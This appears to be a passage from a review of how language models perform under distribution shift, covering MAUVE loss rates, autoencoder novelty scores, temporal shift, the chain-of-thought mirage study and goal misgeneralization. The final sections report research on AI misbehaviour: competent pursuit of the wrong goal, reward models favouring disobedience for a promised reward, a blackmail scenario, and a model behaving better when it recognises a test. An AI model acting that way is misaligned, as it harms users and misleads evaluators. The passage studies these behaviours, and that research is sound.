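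The team measured performance against a comparison model trained on prompts that match the test. Both models answered 100 test prompts per shift, and GPT-4o judged which answer was better. The loss rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o chose the comparison model's answer. The table averages over the three base models.

| Test prompts | MAUVE | Lost | Won | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 0.96 | not measured | not measured | not measured |
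| Another user group | 0.61 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Later period | 0.54 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| Another region | 0.05 | 88% | 1% | 9% |

The prompts shifted least between user groups, but the models lost comparisons about as often there as across regions and twice as often as over time. The user groups were also closest to the training prompts by three other measures, including one based on shared phrases, so the mismatch is not peculiar to MAUVE. In vision, general distances failed to predict performance in much the same way. Similarity and performance were more closely related within one kind of shift. Loss rates tended to rise with the delay between training and test. The prompts from Tokyo and California were unusually similar for two regions (0.54), and the model trained on Tokyo's prompts lost 77% of its comparisons on California's instead of the usual 88%.

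A loss rate measures how often a model does worse in a comparison, not how much worse it does. A model that is slightly worse every time loses every comparison, so the average loss rate of 73% that Seegmiller and Preum describe as a large performance drop could come from small differences. Even two equally good models would each lose 42% of comparisons when 16% of comparisons are ties, so the 44% loss rate for later periods indicates only a small disadvantage.

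The comparison models also differ between the kinds of shift. For a user group or region, the comparison model trained only on prompts from the group or region in the test. For a later period, it trained on a sample from all periods up to and including that one. If the test comes from period 5 and the older model trained on periods 0 to 2, about half of the comparison model's prompts come from those same three periods and only about a sixth come from period 5. This design may explain the lower loss rate over time, so the lower rate is weak evidence that time does less harm than a change of users.

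Repeated prompts from heavy users may also contribute to the high loss rates for groups and regions. Seegmiller and Preum found that heavy users tend to reuse the same template, and both of the Pennsylvania prompts they print ask for a script about American college sport. They removed test prompts from the comparison model's training data, but near copies by the same person could remain and give that model an advantage that has little to do with how people in a region write. A control experiment with two models that were both trained on matching prompts would show how often a model loses without any shift. Seegmiller and Preum computed MAUVE for 72 random pairs of samples but did not report loss rates for them.

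### Distance computed from the model's activations

In LENS, the model under test supplies the lists of numbers for MAUVE, so the result depends on the model. Over time, the average similarity was 0.51 according to Llama3-8B and 0.55 according to Qwen2.5-14B. Suresh and colleagues also measure shift inside the model, but separately for each input. They use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the model's internal activations as a combination of a few features out of thousands. Their score for an activation x is

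$$F(x)=\frac{\|x-\hat x\|^2}{s}+\sum_i z_i\,\log\frac{1-p_i}{p_i}.$$

Here x̂ is the autoencoder's reconstruction of x, and s is its median error on its own training data. z_i is the strength of feature i, and p_i is the share of training examples on which that feature is active. An input scores high if the autoencoder reconstructs it badly or needs rare features to reconstruct it. A feature active on 1% of examples adds 4.6 per unit of strength, while one active on half of them adds nothing.

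Suresh and colleagues tested the idea on inputs that were certainly new by training a small model on simple stories without spelling mistakes and then adding typos. As the share of misspelt words rose from 0 to 100%, the number of active features rose almost linearly, by nearly 30%.

They also put typos into MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. With typos in 5% of the words, accuracy fell from 66.7% to 51.0% for Llama 3.1 8B, from 82.1% to 74.9% for GPT-4o mini and from 91.3% to 86.5% for GPT-5-thinking-nano. Increasing the share of words with typos from 5% to 75% lowered GPT-4o mini's accuracy further to 68.8%, a smaller drop than the first 5% caused.

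These falls are doubtful evidence of a lack of distributional robustness, because models trained on the web have probably seen many typos. For Llama, the autoencoder was trained on a collection of chats, so the score measures how unusual a prompt is among those chats, which may differ from how unusual it is in Llama's training text. The score also requires access to the activations, which Suresh and colleagues did not have for GPT-4o mini and GPT-5-thinking-nano.

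### Text from different years

The date of a text is a simpler measure of distance. It does not depend on any model, and a developer knows it in advance for next year's text. In *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) tested how this distance relates to performance. They trained a separate model on each year of three public collections of web pages, the longest of which covers 2013 to 2025. Every model had 411 million parameters and trained on 8.2 billion tokens (words or parts of words).

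Let L(s, t) be the loss of the model from year s on text from year t, which is the average of −log of the probability it gave to each token. Text from some years is easier to predict than text from others, so Thomas and colleagues subtract the loss of the model trained on the test year itself:

$$\Delta L(s,t)=L(s,t)-L(t,t).$$

In all three collections, this excess loss was smallest between neighbouring years and grew smoothly with the number of years between them. It was also larger for models trained on earlier text and tested on later text than for models trained and tested the other way round.

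No symmetric distance can express this difference, which rules out total variation, Hellinger and Wasserstein distance. Kullback–Leibler divergence can, and it fits this loss exactly. Suppose each model had learned the distribution of its own year perfectly. Then

$$L(s,t)=-\mathbb{E}_{P_t}[\log P_s]=L(t,t)+KL(P_t\,\|\,P_s),$$

so the excess loss would be the divergence of the test year from the training year. Real models learn imperfectly, and the excess loss is only an approximation to it.

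New vocabulary can cause this asymmetry. Suppose a word makes up one token in a million in early text and one in a thousand in later text, while all other words keep their relative frequencies. The divergence is 0.0059 for a model trained on the early text and tested on the later text, and 0.0010 in the opposite direction. The first is larger because the early model assigns a very low probability to a word that appears often in the later text, while the later model only assigns too much probability to a word that rarely appears in the early text.

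However, the amount of shift varies from year to year. The largest yearly change in the mix of topics came in 2017, when Common Crawl, the organisation that collected the pages, extended its coverage. The number of websites doubled in one of the collections and tripled in the other two. Part of the measured shift therefore reflects a change in how Common Crawl gathered text. The average position of the documents in a language model's embedding space also moved steadily away from its 2013 position. Within a single collection, it eventually moved about as far as the distance between two of the collections in 2013.

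The subtraction is impossible for commercial models because nobody outside the company can train a version of the model on data from a single year. Thomas and colleagues instead measured how two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, Sol and Luna, score on test questions from different years, with reasoning switched off and no tools. Both models did better on later articles when the questions were about news from 2007 to 2020, but they did worse on later papers in a task that asks which paper a scientific passage cites, with papers from 2012 to 2025.

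These opposite trends do not show whether distance in time helps or harms. OpenAI may have used more news from recent years, which would make the recent articles closer to the training data. The citation task offers the model all the papers the source cites, so it gets harder if later papers have longer reference lists. Without a model trained on matching data, the score mixes the effect of the shift with the difficulty of each year's questions.

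Dates are still useful for predicting scores. Across 19 open models and 12 dated data sets, the most recent year's score predicted the next year's better than older scores did. Using only the latest year reduced the average prediction error by about a third compared with averaging all earlier years. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the error in predicting next month's score more than doubled when the evaluation was 12 months old rather than one month old.

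How quickly a test becomes outdated depends on the subject. Thomas and colleagues used text with known dates to choose between models pretrained on all earlier years and models pretrained on only the last five. When they used the latest year's text, they chose the better model in 97% of cases. When they used five-year-old text from general web pages, they chose correctly only 51% of the time, which is about chance. For biomedical abstracts and scientific preprints, older text worked about as well as recent text.

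### Constructed tasks in which the novelty is known

A researcher who invents the task can know exactly what a model was trained on. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, did this to study chain of thought, the intermediate steps that a language model writes before its answer. Their tasks apply operations to strings of letters. One operation moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, and the other moves the first letter to the end. Applied in that order, they turn BOAT into OBNG and then into BNGO. The prompt contains only the string and a label for each operation, and the model has to write out the intermediate string and the result.

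The table gives the share of tests on which the whole output was correct. The first column of results is for a model trained from scratch. The last two are for larger pretrained models that the team fine-tuned on the same kind of data.

| What is new in the test | From scratch | LLaMA3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| The combination of two known operations | 0.01% | 8.52% | 0.01% |
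| One of the operations | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Both operations | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought reasoning works on data like the training data and breaks down even under moderate shifts. The second row is the best evidence for this. A model trained on both operations, in three of the four possible pairs, failed on the fourth. Its intermediate string was always right, but it then continued as in a pair it had been trained on. Another model was trained on the two operations in only one order and tested on the other. Its answer was always right, because the order doesn't affect the result, but its intermediate string was always wrong.

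The last two rows are much weaker evidence. The label of an unknown operation does not describe what the operation does, so any reasoner that had seen only the training examples, including a person, would be expected to score zero.

The models generalized just as poorly to new lengths. One trained only on strings of four letters got every string of four right and every string of two, three, five or six wrong. Training on text of varied lengths helped. After fine-tuning on problems with two operations, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B failed on nearly all problems with one or three.

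Accuracy fell further as the format of the query changed more. When the team inserted, deleted or replaced 5% of the tokens in the query, LLaMA3-8B's accuracy fell from 100% to 32%, and Qwen3-14B's was 10%. When they changed 30% of the tokens, LLaMA3-8B's accuracy was about 1% and Qwen3-14B's was 0.2%. But deleting a letter from the string changes the problem itself, so some of these errors may be correct answers to a different question.

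To explain the results, Zhao and colleagues prove an upper bound on how much the test loss exceeds the training loss. The bound is a multiple of the total variation between the two distributions, plus a term for sampling error. When every test problem uses a combination that is missing from the training data, total variation is at its maximum of 1, and the bound allows any error at all. The sampling term also assumes that the model is independent of the examples used to measure its training loss, but the model was trained on those examples.

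Another of their experiments shows how little total variation explains here. Adding examples of the new combination, about 0.015% of the training data, was enough for the model to learn it quickly and go from almost complete failure to success. Counted over all the training examples, this reduces the total variation from the test distribution only from 1 to 0.99985. The distance to the nearest training example would have reflected the addition much better, because it falls as soon as the training data contain a few similar cases.

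The study also defines separate distances for task, length and format. For tasks, it counts new letters, new operations and new combinations, and someone has to choose how much weight each gets. For format, it uses the similarity between a prompt and the closest training prompt. For length, it starts from a formula for the error itself,

$$\varepsilon(L)=\varepsilon_0+(1-\varepsilon_0)\Big(1-e^{-(L-L_0)^2/2\sigma^2}\Big),$$

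where L₀ is the length in training, ε₀ the error at that length and σ a width fitted to the results. The distance is then an increasing function of ε(L) − ε₀, the additional error. A distance defined in this way rises with the error by construction, so it cannot be evidence that distance causes errors.

Goedecke raises broader objections in *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?* The model in the study had roughly 600,000 parameters, which he considers far too few for reasoning. He argues that applying fixed operations to letters is computation, whereas reasoning involves weighing several approaches and abandoning a wrong one. He also points out that people reason badly outside their own field, and that the study did not compare the models with people.

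The revised version of the study partly answers the objection about size. It includes models of up to 3 billion parameters trained from scratch and the fine-tuned LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B, all of which fail in similar ways. But the fine-tuned models still had to produce a short fixed sequence of strings, with no chance to notice a mistake and try again, so Goedecke's objection about the kind of task still applies. The objection about people also still applies, and it matters most for new combinations of known operations, because a person could probably work those out.

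None of this sets a limit on what the newest models can do. In May 2026 a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question in mathematics. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reports that all the researchers interviewed accept that negative results, especially from smaller open models, may not apply to the latest ones, but that they disagree about what the successes mean. Subbarao Kambhampati, of Arizona State University, suspects that the models perform "approximate retrieval", combining pieces of reasoning they have seen. Sébastien Bubeck, of OpenAI, says that the model reasons as a human would.

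Solving an open problem shows that a model can do more than copy, because the training text cannot have contained the solution. It does not show robustness at a known distance, because nobody has measured how far such problems lie from the training text. The distance would also depend on what one compares. For example, the statement of the unit distance problem has been in the literature for decades, and the methods used in the proof may have been too, so only their combination may be new.

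### Competence and goals under shift

The experiments so far measure whether a model can do the task. A model that acts on someone's behalf can also fail by competently pursuing the wrong goal. Suppose a travel assistant was trained only on customers who wanted the cheapest flight, and a customer now asks for the fastest. One assistant might get confused and book nothing, while another might efficiently book a cheap flight with three changes. Both score zero on the task, although the second has also spent the customer's money.

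Robustness therefore has two dimensions for such models, because a distribution shift can impair a model's competence, its pursuit of the intended goal, or both. Making competence more robust is an improvement only if the model also keeps pursuing the intended goal after the shift. Otherwise, an assistant that competently pursues the wrong goal does more harm than one that stops working in unfamiliar situations.

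Separating the two requires an estimate of what the model could do if it tried. Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, developed one for reward models, which judge which of two responses follows an instruction better. They define elicitation as

$$\text{elicitation}=\frac{\text{accuracy on the new data after tuning on the old data}}{\text{accuracy on the new data after tuning on such data}}.$$

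The denominator represents what the model is capable of. Suppose a reward model scores 60% on a new kind of instruction. If tuning on a few hundred examples of that kind raises the score to 90%, elicitation is 60/90, or 67%, and the model had an ability it was not using on those instructions. If the score stays at 60%, elicitation is 100% and the model lacks the ability. The method can give a wrong result if the examples teach the model a new skill, so Clymer and colleagues used at most 650.

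They built 69 shifts, and the models at first seemed to perform well. LLaMA-30B, tuned to judge answers to Python programming tasks, was right on 84% of questions about American history, where guessing gives 50%. That score does not show whether the model prefers following instructions or prefers ordinary-looking text, because both preferences lead to much the same choices on those questions. Other tests showed that the models had often learned to prefer text resembling what people write on the internet. When a prompt offered a reward such as $100 for disobeying an instruction, they frequently favoured the response that disobeyed. On a selection of the 15 hardest shifts, even the methods that beat ordinary tuning were close to guessing or worse on six.

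*How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, which OpenAI published in March 2026, examines how a model's behaviour changes with closeness to particular training documents. It compares three copies of a model about the size of o4-mini. One copy trained on 230,000 invented documents, such as news features and film plots, in which an AI faces a temptation and behaves well. The second trained on the same number of documents in which the AI behaves badly, and the third skipped this stage. All three then went through the same reasoning training, with no safety training. They did about equally well on science questions and programming problems, so a difference in competence does not explain how they behaved.

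| Test | Resemblance to the documents | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions about similar stories | close | good documents best, bad documents worst |
| The same format, from a safety textbook | slightly less close | same order, smaller differences |
| Conversations | distant | good and bad documents mostly alike, both level with or above no documents |
| Tasks carried out as an agent | distant | no significant difference on average |

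The documents' message had less influence as the tests became less like the documents. This is reassuring for anyone who fears that stories about malicious AI will make models malicious, but discouraging for anyone who hopes to improve models with stories about good AI. The difference between the copies shrank with distance, but this does not mean that their behaviour got worse. In conversations, even the copy trained on bad examples behaved at least as well as the one without documents. OpenAI suggests that any documents about misbehaving AI may make the subject more salient to the model, however the stories end.

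Results on individual tests were less consistent than the averages. In a scenario that tempts the model to blackmail someone, the copy trained on good examples behaved better than the one trained on bad examples. On a benchmark about concern for human well-being, the copy trained on bad examples did better. OpenAI tried only one set of documents at one point in training, so other documents or earlier exposure might have a more lasting effect.

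OpenAI did not measure the distances either. It ranked the tests by how much they resemble the documents, but the tests differ in format as well as content, from multiple choice to conversation to tool use. A better test of distance would keep the format fixed and move the situations away from the documents step by step, as the graded tests do with images.

Measuring goals is also difficult because a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave better for that reason, a problem that largely does not affect measuring competence. OpenAI says its experiment did not control for this. For such a model, tests and real use are different distributions, so it could behave well on every shifted test set an evaluator builds and still behave badly in use, even when the situations are otherwise the same.
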